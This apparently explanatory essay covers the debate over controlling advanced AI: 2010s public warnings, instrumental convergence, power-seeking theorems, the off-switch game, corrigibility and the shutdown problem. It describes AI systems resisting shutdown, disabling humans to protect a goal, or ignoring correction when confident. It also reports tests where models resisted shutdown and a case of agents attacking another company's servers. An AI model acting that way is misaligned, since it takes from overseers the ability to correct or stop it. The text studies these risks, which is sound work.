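# Whether AI systems can be reliably controlled, and the case for slowing their development

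## What did public figures warn of in the 2010s, and what did they ask for?

As artificial intelligence (AI) has improved, people have argued over whether anyone can control it, and whether developers should slow down until someone knows how. Between 2014 and 2017, several famous people brought this argument from a small research community into the news. They included the physicist Stephen Hawking; Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX; and Sam Altman, a start-up investor who co-founded the AI developer OpenAI at the end of 2015.

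Most of the public figures who warned about AI in the 2010s asked for something much milder than a halt, although many people believe they called for one. Some of the best-known warnings came with no request.

### What AI meant in 2014

Much of the field's progress in those years came from machine learning. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer collects examples, chooses a way of scoring the program's answers, and lets an algorithm adjust the numbers inside the program until the scores rise, rather than writing out the rules herself. In a neural network, those numbers set the strength of the connections between many simple units. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different actions instead of learning from ready-made examples, and comes to favour the actions that earn a reward, such as points in a game.

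AI had produced some impressive results by early 2015, when Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2* singled out programs that captioned photographs of complex scenes and others that beat people at unfamiliar video games using only the screen and the controls. However, each system did only one kind of thing. Scharping (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, pointed out that a program that excels at chess fails when asked to describe a chair. Researchers call such systems narrow AI, and they use the term general AI for a machine whose reasoning carries over from one task to another. No general AI existed in 2014, so the warnings rested on arguments about future systems and on very little observation.

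Part of the argument was that programs can meet their goals in ways people don't expect. Most work on machine intelligence involves a "fitness function", which is whatever the program tries to optimise. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, recalled learning as a student that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways". In Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that if you tell a very intelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible, "you'll arrive chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

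Tegmark's car is an example of malfunction, in which a system causes harm by behaving in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. The car is in working order and follows the order exactly, but the order left out most of what the passenger wanted. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Misuse is harm that results when a person directs a system to a harmful end. Altman's examples were attacks on financial markets and on air traffic control. Better alignment with the user does not prevent misuse and may make it easier, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to crash a market.

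Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. A system that malfunctions but can still be stopped does not meet this definition. Reliable control is the ability to keep a system within set limits, and to correct or stop it, in nearly all the conditions it will meet. Above all, the people who issued the warnings doubted that anyone could reliably control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

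### The warnings, 2014 to 2017

*Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article prompted by a Hollywood film, appeared in spring 2014. Hawking wrote it with Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They warned of autonomous weapons in the near term and economic dislocation in the medium term. Looking further ahead, they saw no physical law that would prevent a machine from computing better than a human brain. They also took up the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 idea that such a machine could improve its own design and the improved version could do the same again, a process now called recursive self-improvement. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

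They argued that nobody would simply wait if aliens announced their arrival in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the arrival of superhuman machines. The comparison assumes that such machines are on their way, which sceptics dispute. But even a modest chance of their arrival would justify having more than a handful of people work on it.

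Many later statements drew on *Superintelligence* (2014), which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a few months after the article. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people would have reason to gather resources and resist interference whatever its final goal, so its makers would need to work out how to control it before building it. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic.

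Musk made his most quoted remark while answering an audience question at an MIT conference on 24 October 2014 (date from Live Science's *Elon Musk*). Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) printed the answer in full. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and compared its developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. He did not explain how control would fail. His request was also tentative. He said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

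Hawking made his most quoted remark in December 2014, when an interviewer asked about the new software he used to speak, which learned to suggest his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he praised such primitive forms of AI but said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was again recursive self-improvement. He argued that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up with a machine that redesigned itself at an ever faster rate. The BBC did not report that he asked for any action.

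A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, published an open letter, dated to 11 January 2015 in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). More than 70 scientists and safety researchers signed at the outset, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre. The total has since passed 11,000. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and rather mild. Its signatories wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and recommended more research so that society could have these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The closest they came to defining the problem was "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

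A longer document that accompanied the letter divided the work into four areas. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security covers deliberate manipulation from outside. Control concerns what people can still do after they have built the system wrong. These categories separate a malfunction from losing the ability to repair it, while Musk's demon metaphor and Hawking's forecast don't clearly distinguish the two.

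Tegmark had looked for wording that both worried and unworried researchers could accept. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom and Russell signed the letter, as did the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Yann LeCun, and the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. Oren Etzioni, who in 2017 would dismiss Musk's fears as a distraction, also signed. He and the heads of the laboratories would probably not have signed a demand that the laboratories stop.

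Gates added his own warning on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to the version printed in *Cosmos* magazine, he expected machines first to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern. He said that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. He did not call for any action, and in the same session he described an AI assistant that he was helping Microsoft build. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that when Reddit users raised the subject again in March 2016, he said he had not seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation". He still thought regulation worth discussing, because a few people controlling an extremely intelligent system would hold dangerous power. This concern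 is about misuse, and it applies even if the system stays under human control.

Altman had published a proposal a year earlier. In his first post, he explained how a superhuman machine could be deadly without being hostile. Most goals can make use of resources that people now use, and survival helps with nearly any goal, so a system indifferent to people might kill them as a side effect. He compared this to the way people kill bacteria by washing their hands, without any ill will. He granted that such machines were probably some way off and that researchers had made little progress in forty years on the hardest parts, such as learning and creativity.

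In his second post Altman asked governments to regulate, and said what the rules should cover:

- Governments would watch for groups anywhere in the world that were training a very capable system or already using one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do.
- Developers past a certain point would work only on computers with no network connection, obtain human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of their code to outside review.
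- The first superhuman system would have to do no harm to humanity and to detect rival systems without acting against them. Otherwise it was to have no effect on the world.
- Public money would go to groups that complied, above all to those doing safety research.
- Over a longer period, people would work out how to live alongside such machines.

Altman expected his proposed safeguards to catch accidental errors and little else, since "humans will always be the weak link". He also admitted that nobody knew how to implement the rules for the first superhuman system. He wanted the regulations to slow innovation as little as possible.

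By January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held its Asilomar conference in California, competition between developers had become a separate concern. The participants drew up 23 principles, listed in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The fifth, "Race Avoidance", is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". In an AI race of this kind, developers or states gain by being first and are therefore tempted to spend less on safety. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, written for the institute, Conn (2017) explained that the teams that succeed first gain the money, prestige and market power.

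Other principles cover alignment (the tenth), people's right to choose which decisions they hand over to machines (the sixteenth) and an arms race in autonomous weapons (the eighteenth). The twenty-second requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves. None of the 23 limits the speed of development. Under the race principle, competitors would agree on a safety standard and then, presumably, develop AI as fast as the standard allowed. The principle names no body to set the standard and no penalty for ignoring it.

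Competition between companies was central to the case for regulating AI that Musk made to US state governors on 15 July 2017. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he first argued that regulators normally act only after accidents, public outcry and years of resistance from industry. He thought this delay was tolerable for cars and medicines, whose failures harm some people, but not for a technology that might harm everyone. Second, he argued that a company cannot hold back alone, because a competitor that builds AI will "crush" one that does not, and shareholders will ask why it is falling behind. In his view, only a regulator can restrain all the firms at once. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) adds an example from the same session, in which an AI system uses hacking and disinformation to start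 a war and so raise the value of defence investments. This seems closer to malfunction than misuse, since the system itself comes up with war as the means.

### Did anyone ask for a halt?

| Speaker | Date | Danger named | Request made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek | Spring 2014 | Loss of control; autonomous weapons | Research |
| Musk at MIT (Salon) | 24 October 2014 | Loss of control | Regulation, perhaps international |
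| Hawking to the BBC | December 2014 | Loss of control | None |
| Open letter (Future of Life Institute) | 11 January 2015 | Malfunction; loss of control in the accompanying document | Research |
| Gates on Reddit (Cosmos) | 28 January 2015 | Superintelligence, with no mechanism given | None |
| Altman | Early 2015 | Misuse, malfunction, loss of control | Regulation and research; slowing for some developers, speeding up for others |
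| Asilomar principles (Future of Life Institute) | January 2017 | Malfunction, loss of control, race | Research and coordination |
| Musk to the governors (e-Discovery Team) | 15 July 2017 | Malfunction, race | Regulation, with a pause or slower work until regulators are satisfied |

None of the people in the table demanded a stop to AI research. Their most frequent request was for research, which fits their description of the problem as safety work lagging behind work on capability. That gap can be closed by speeding up safety work or slowing down capability work, and nearly all of them chose to speed up safety work. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which spent it on research grants.

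People understandably believed that these figures wanted a halt. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented Gates as the latest recruit to an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team", although he was working on an AI product at the time. The two bleakest short quotations, Hawking's about the end of the human race and Musk's about the demon, circulated with a very vague policy proposal or none at all. Readers who hear that a technology may kill everyone naturally assume that the speaker wants it stopped.

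The eight statements are also less independent than they look in a table. Tegmark co-wrote the first and co-founded the institute behind two others. Hawking and Musk were advisers to that institute, Gates cited Musk by name, and Altman referred his readers to Bostrom. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger than agreement among unconnected people would be.

Two of the rows do mention speed. Altman hoped government rules could "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He never said how an official would tell them apart, but his proposals imply that the good ones are those who comply. They would get public money, while the others would lose their backers, because most venture funds and large companies do not want to break major laws. This works only on developers who need lawful money or can be found, which is presumably why his list begins with a search for hidden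 projects. He answered the objection that regulation would hand the lead to another country by saying that "a little bit of regulation" could not cancel the head start of American companies. Altman wanted to change who got there first, and cared much less about when.

Musk went further when he spoke to the governors, saying that regulators should tell the companies "you all need to really pause and make sure this is safe". The companies could go ahead once the regulators were convinced. He added, "But otherwise, slow down." Inverse reported that last sentence, but Morris's widely available account in Fortune has an ellipsis in its place, so Fortune's readers saw the call to pause but not the instruction to slow down.

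This is an outright but conditional request for slower development, made well before 2020. A pause usually means halting a defined kind of AI work for a period, and Musk specified neither the work nor the period. He drew a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Certification holds a product back until it passes, but doesn't stop anyone from designing the next one. Musk also told the governors that he was against overregulation. About three weeks later, Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, attributed a still more modest wish to him.

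"I try to convince people to slow down AI, to regulate AI," Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018, according to TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018). "This was futile." He said that he had tried for years and had warned President Obama in person. His public statements support this only in part, since in his 2014 answer at MIT he discussed oversight but not speed. Musk is the only source for what he told Obama in private. None of the other speakers in the table made a comparable public request in these statements, and the Future of Life Institute did not ask laboratories to pause the training of their largest models until March 2023.

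## Can a machine more capable than its makers be controlled in principle?

Nobody has proved that people cannot control a machine more capable than themselves, or shown how they could. Those who warned about such machines in the 2010s tended to be pessimistic, mostly because of informal arguments. Computer scientists and philosophers have since stated several of those arguments mathematically, which makes their assumptions easier to see.

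Much of this work is about the off switch. If people can always switch a system off, most of its other faults are tolerable, so a great deal depends on whether a very capable machine would interfere with the switch.

### Why a machine might protect itself

An instrumental goal is something worth having because it helps with something else, as money does for most people. Bostrom's and Altman's warnings both relied on the idea that a few instrumental goals help with almost every final goal. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

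1. A system picks the actions that it predicts will best achieve its goal.
2. Once someone has switched it off, it can't act, so it will usually achieve less.
3. If two plans are otherwise equal, it will therefore pick the one that makes a switch-off less likely.
4. Money, energy and computing power also help with most goals, so it has a similar reason to gather them.

The steps don't involve fear, ambition or any wish to live. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present in advanced systems unless designers counteract them. He expected systems to protect themselves and acquire resources, and almost all of them to protect their goals from modification. A system built to make paperclips can predict that there will be fewer paperclips if someone gives it a different goal.

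In 2012 Bostrom stated the claim in the form philosophers now usually discuss, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis concerns agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. According to it, certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The warning in *Superintelligence* rests on this thesis.

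Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way, and that the robot could press a button that disables her first. The robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves her alone, and every time if it presses the button. Given its only goal, pressing the button is the better plan, however small the chance of a switch-off.

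If the designers add a penalty for disabling a person, the result reverses as long as the penalty is worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee. The example therefore shows what can happen when a goal leaves out something people care about. It doesn't show whether designers will keep leaving such things out, which is the question Russell's opponents pressed.

### The dispute between LeCun and Russell

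The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist in 2019, both objected that intelligence is separate from a drive to dominate. People have such a drive because they evolved in competition with each other. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines, which did not evolve, would want to dominate only if somebody built that wish into them.

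*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces Russell's reply under LeCun's Facebook post about the article. Russell pointed out that the coffee robot's best plan for fetching coffee included disabling the human, even though nobody had built a drive for survival into it. This is a good answer to the article, which dealt with instincts and not with instrumental goals. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them goals with no safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes.

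He replied more specifically that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would include safeguards in the objective and keep a way to add new ones when unforeseen behaviour appeared. He also argued that any machine is physically vulnerable, just as people are vulnerable to viruses far less intelligent than they are. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would, he said, win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

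The point about delivered coffee is correct, and it favours giving machines short tasks with a clear end. But it doesn't help before the task ends, or when the goal is open-ended, such as running a company profitably. The guardian machine would also need a correctly specified objective. LeCun's most important reply is that designers could correct the objective later, and much of the discussion was about this claim.

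Russell cited Facebook as evidence. He argued that the company had given a system the wrong objective, choosing posts to maximise clicks, and had connected it to billions of people. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, as one would expect when side effects emerge. Russell thought this proved his point, since the company had to stop because the objective was wrong.

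Both were right about Facebook. The objective was wrong, and people corrected it. But Facebook's ranking program had no means of resisting its engineers, and Omohundro argues that a more capable system would have a reason to resist this kind of correction. LeCun assumes in his reply that people will still be able to correct such a system, which is the point in dispute.

Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, suspected that the two sides disagreed partly about how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to humanity's survival. Bengio added that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and people have less time to react. LeCun thought it was too early to argue about any of this, because nobody had a good design for a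 machine that could find new strategies for itself in the real world. This argument has held up less well than his others, because developers now sell agents that browse the web and write and run their own programs.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell's robot has one particular goal, but Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to establish a result about most goals, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they revised over the next two years.

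Suppose, for example, an agent can end up in one of three states. One is "off", and the other two lie behind a door. The agent can stay for good in whichever state it picks, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three states, and "off" gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by going through the door. With 99 states behind the door, 99% of the ways to assign the rewards favour staying on.

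The general theorem concerns an agent choosing between two actions that lead to separate parts of its world. If the futures available after the first action include a copy of all those available after the second, then for most ways of shuffling the rewards, the first action is at least as likely to be the best one. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent could expect to do from a given position, averaged over the rewards it might have. An agent that has been switched off has only one future, so shutdown is usually a poor choice.

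*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removed the assumption that the agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real system does. The result holds for many ways of making decisions, as long as changing the decision-maker's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

The theorems are about keeping options open, which is a narrower result than the title of the first paper suggests. Turner and colleagues show in an appendix that seeking power "can be a detour", so an action that gives an agent more power is not always more likely to be the best one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

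*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes the most detailed case that the theorems do not support fears of catastrophe. Thorstad first argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that machines will disempower humanity therefore has to show that they want power so much that almost nothing else restrains them. He adds that power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

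He then uses the counting argument against itself. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland offers more futures than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most agents should choose to enter it. If they would, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead recognize that all of Dreamland amounts to the same thing, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, including whether they avoid shutdown.

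Thorstad's most damaging objection is that nobody assigns rewards by shuffling them. If a person would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, we can swap those preferences on paper, but that doesn't show that the person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of available crimes doesn't make that any more likely. Training, like upbringing, favours some values over others. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that under this assumption, learning not to steal garden snakes would make a system no less likely to steal an albino one.

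In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds less support for instrumental convergence than Bostrom did. He finds that rationality would bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, and towards keeping its options open. But disempowering humanity might close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the bias towards keeping desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can change its goals without being irrational. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a desire for power comes in degrees, and that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors.

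These criticisms refute the claim that catastrophe follows from rationality alone. They don't show that capable machines will be safe, because most of them assume the machine has learned to care about people. Thorstad thinks this is fairly likely. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes one, but it's weak evidence about what an agent would do during a long task when nobody asks it to judge its plan. Neither the theorems nor the criticisms settle whether capable machines will be safe, because that depends on what training instils, which is a question for experiment.

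### The off-switch game

Russell proposed a different solution, which was to make machines unsure of what people want. He argued that machines protect their off switches because designers give them fixed goals, which the machines treat as certainly correct. An unsure machine might instead treat someone reaching for the switch as useful information about what people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this idea with one robot and one human. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can take a particular action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

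Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and -20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The robot should therefore wait, and the extra 2 points are the expected harm that the human prevents.

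People make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action then goes ahead with probability 1 - *e*, which contributes 9 - 9*e*, and the bad one goes ahead with probability *e*, which subtracts 2*e*. Waiting is therefore worth 9 - 11*e*, which is more than the 7 from acting without asking only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that thinks the human is wrong more often than that expects to do better by ignoring her.

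The threshold depends heavily on how sure the robot is. Keeping the same payoffs and changing only its confidence gives these results:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 - 13*e* | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 - 11*e* | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 - 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 - 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

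Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the general case, a robot with any real doubt about whether its action is good has a positive reason to let a perfectly rational human switch it off. That reason weakens as the doubt shrinks. A robot with no doubt will accept the off switch only if the human is perfectly rational. The researchers regard some disobedience as desirable. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

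A machine far more capable than its makers might consider their judgment as unreliable as a toddler's. It would have learned a great deal about what people want, so it would be more confident in its own choices, and it would also notice more of people's mistakes. Both would give it less reason to defer to them. If it is 99.9% confident and that confidence is justified, its action will be bad only once in a thousand times, so people lose little when it doesn't defer. If the confidence is misplaced, they lose the off switch when they need it, and they may not be able to tell whether the confidence is justified.

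The human's lack of information has a similar effect, even when she reasons perfectly. In the original game, she knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot know things about the situation that she doesn't, and finds that it can then be best for a helpful robot to avoid shutdown, because she may make the wrong decision.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that a machine's uncertainty about what people want does not guarantee that it will obey them. He gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, which it is 90% sure she will like. The value of the booking to her could be anything from -10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preferences. But Alice might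 mumble, lie or misunderstand her own wishes, and the robot should stop asking once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%.

Designers could try to make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but it would then have a false picture of human psychology and would do badly at any task that required an accurate one. Neth also doubts that a robot would always value the information in Alice's answer. The proof assumes that the robot maximises its average payoff and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A robot that gave extra weight to the worst case might reasonably prefer not to hear evidence that could mislead it, and no real machine has enough computing power to revise its beliefs perfectly in every case.

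Neth's deeper complaint is that the game replaces one difficulty with another. Russell wanted uncertain machines because nobody can write down exactly what people value. But whether an uncertain machine obeys depends on the beliefs it starts with, and the right ones are presumably just as hard to write down. Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that a machine will defer faces a dilemma, because strong assumptions may not be true of real machines and weak ones don't prove much. He does not reject the broader plan of having machines learn what people want. The game still provides a useful goal, a machine that treats correction as evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that this evidence will always outweigh the machine's other beliefs.

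### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Another approach is to make the machine accept correction whether or not it agrees. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues named this property corrigibility. A corrigible agent meets four conditions:

- It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
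- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is very hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects to score 100 if it carries on working. If shutting down earns it 90, it has a reason to keep people away from the off button. If shutting down earns it 110, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. At exactly 100 it is indifferent, so it has no reason to repair a broken button. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this indifference is the best that Soares and his colleagues achieved.

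The philosopher Elliott Thornley shows in *The Shutdown Problem* that this difficulty involves more than choosing the right number. He asks for less than full corrigibility: an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. But he proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some seemingly innocuous conditions often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

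The first theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and does not mind tampering with the shutdown button as such. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably keep it from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will cause one. It leaves the button alone only when it has no preference between the two. This indifference is hard to combine with usefulness, because a useful agent cares about outcomes, which usually depend on whether it is still running.

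As a remedy, Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in five minutes, but it has no preference between any outcome that takes five minutes and any that takes ten. It therefore gains nothing, by its own preferences, from staying on longer. An ordinary tie would not be enough, because an extra coin on either side would break it. This agent still has no preference after a coin is added, and philosophers call such preferences incomplete.

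Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to behave like this in simple grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares, collects coins, and can extend the game by stepping on a button. They scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available game length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

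Thorstad points out that this measure of usefulness leaves out something important. Suppose a game lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five and collect far more coins. An ordinary agent learns to extend it. A neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins it would gain, and still receives the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An assistant that didn't care whether it lasted until the end of a job would be a poor assistant, although the loss would be smaller if people, rather than the agent, decided how long it should run. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by treating shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a human whose wishes it doesn't fully know.

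Thorstad doubts that designers need to accept this trade-off. He compares a machine to his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found but prefers to drop it once he asks. Similarly, a machine that cares at all about people's wishes should take a request to shut down seriously, because the request is evidence that something may be badly wrong. Thornley's theorem does not account for the request. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad thinks this evidence is too limited to predict what a machine would do if only its obedience could prevent a catastrophe.

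The example of the dog is a fair reply to the claim that the theorem makes disobedience inevitable. But dogs obey because people bred and trained them to, and because a person is usually a better judge than a dog of what is safe to eat. The second reason doesn't apply to a machine more capable than its makers. If it is confident, it might treat the request as a mistake, as Neth's robot does with Alice's answer. Its obedience then has to come from its training rather than from respect for its makers' judgement.

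All these models also involve one machine with one off switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a switch works well for a system on known hardware, but distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a system has already passed its output to other systems and organisations, turning it off may not undo what they have done with that output, even if the system was perfectly obedient.

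### What computer science rules out

The off-switch results concern what a machine would choose to do. A separate argument is that people could never check a powerful enough machine in advance. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this claim on the theory of computation. It assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and concludes that nobody could guarantee to contain it.

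The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. A perfect harm checker would correctly determine, for any program, whether running it would cause harm. If we had one, we could take any harmless program that might never finish and write a new program that runs it and then, if it finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when the old one finishes, so checking the new program for harm would determine whether the old one finishes. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist.

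This proof is valid, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It applies equally to a checker for spreadsheets or video games, since people can write a program of any kind to run another program first. Turing ruled out a single method that gives the right answer in every case. Programmers have always worked within this limit, and they can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a loop written to count to a thousand and then exit will stop.

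A checker is therefore possible if it approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others, including some that are harmless. Designers can then write their programs so that the proof is easy. Suppose a very complicated controller runs the heating in a greenhouse, and its commands pass through a few lines of code that block any setting above 30 degrees. To prove that no higher setting reaches the heater, an engineer needs to check only those lines and the fact that the controller can't bypass them. She doesn't need to understand the controller, however clever it is. Engineers have proved much more demanding properties of real software, including a compiler and the core of an operating system.

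The same method could in principle limit a very capable machine, but it faces two serious obstacles. First, an engineer can only prove what she can state exactly. She can do this for "no setting above 30 degrees" but not for "no harm to anyone", and a machine that gives advice can cause harm through a person who follows the advice. Second, the proof covers only the ways the limit could be broken that she has thought of. It does not cover a faulty heater or a gardener whom the controller persuades to remove the limit. Tighter limits make the proof stronger but reduce the useful work the machine can do.

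In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gathers impossibility arguments from several fields and concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. This may well be true, but nobody fully controls aircraft or power stations either. Reliable control is a lower standard because it allows for rare failures, and no impossibility theorem rules it out. Yampolskiy's claim that nobody has shown control to be possible is better supported. Today's large neural networks contain billions of adjusted numbers, and developers did not design them to be easy to check. Nobody can yet prove much about how they will behave, so developers mostly have to rely on testing.

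## How do AI systems malfunction, and how reliable are they now?

Most of what people know about AI's reliability comes from tests and accidents. The failures have become more serious as the systems have become more capable. In 2016, a program meant to race a boat drove it in circles instead. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents taking a test attacked another company's servers. A classification that researchers drew up in 2016 explains much of both failures.

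### Five kinds of accident

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) left superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because they thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation, and that ordinary machine learning already raised problems people could study by experiment. (Dario Amodei was then at Google and now runs the AI developer Anthropic.) Their term "accident" means much the same as "malfunction". Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

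Negative side effects come from an objective that covers one task and ignores everything else. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

A general penalty for changing things is hard to write. If the robot loses reward whenever the room differs from how it started, it has a reason to stop other people from moving anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. Penalising influence over the world has similar problems. One well-known measure of influence depends on how many different outcomes a robot can choose between. A button that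 cuts off power to a million homes adds little to this measure, because the robot can only press it or not.

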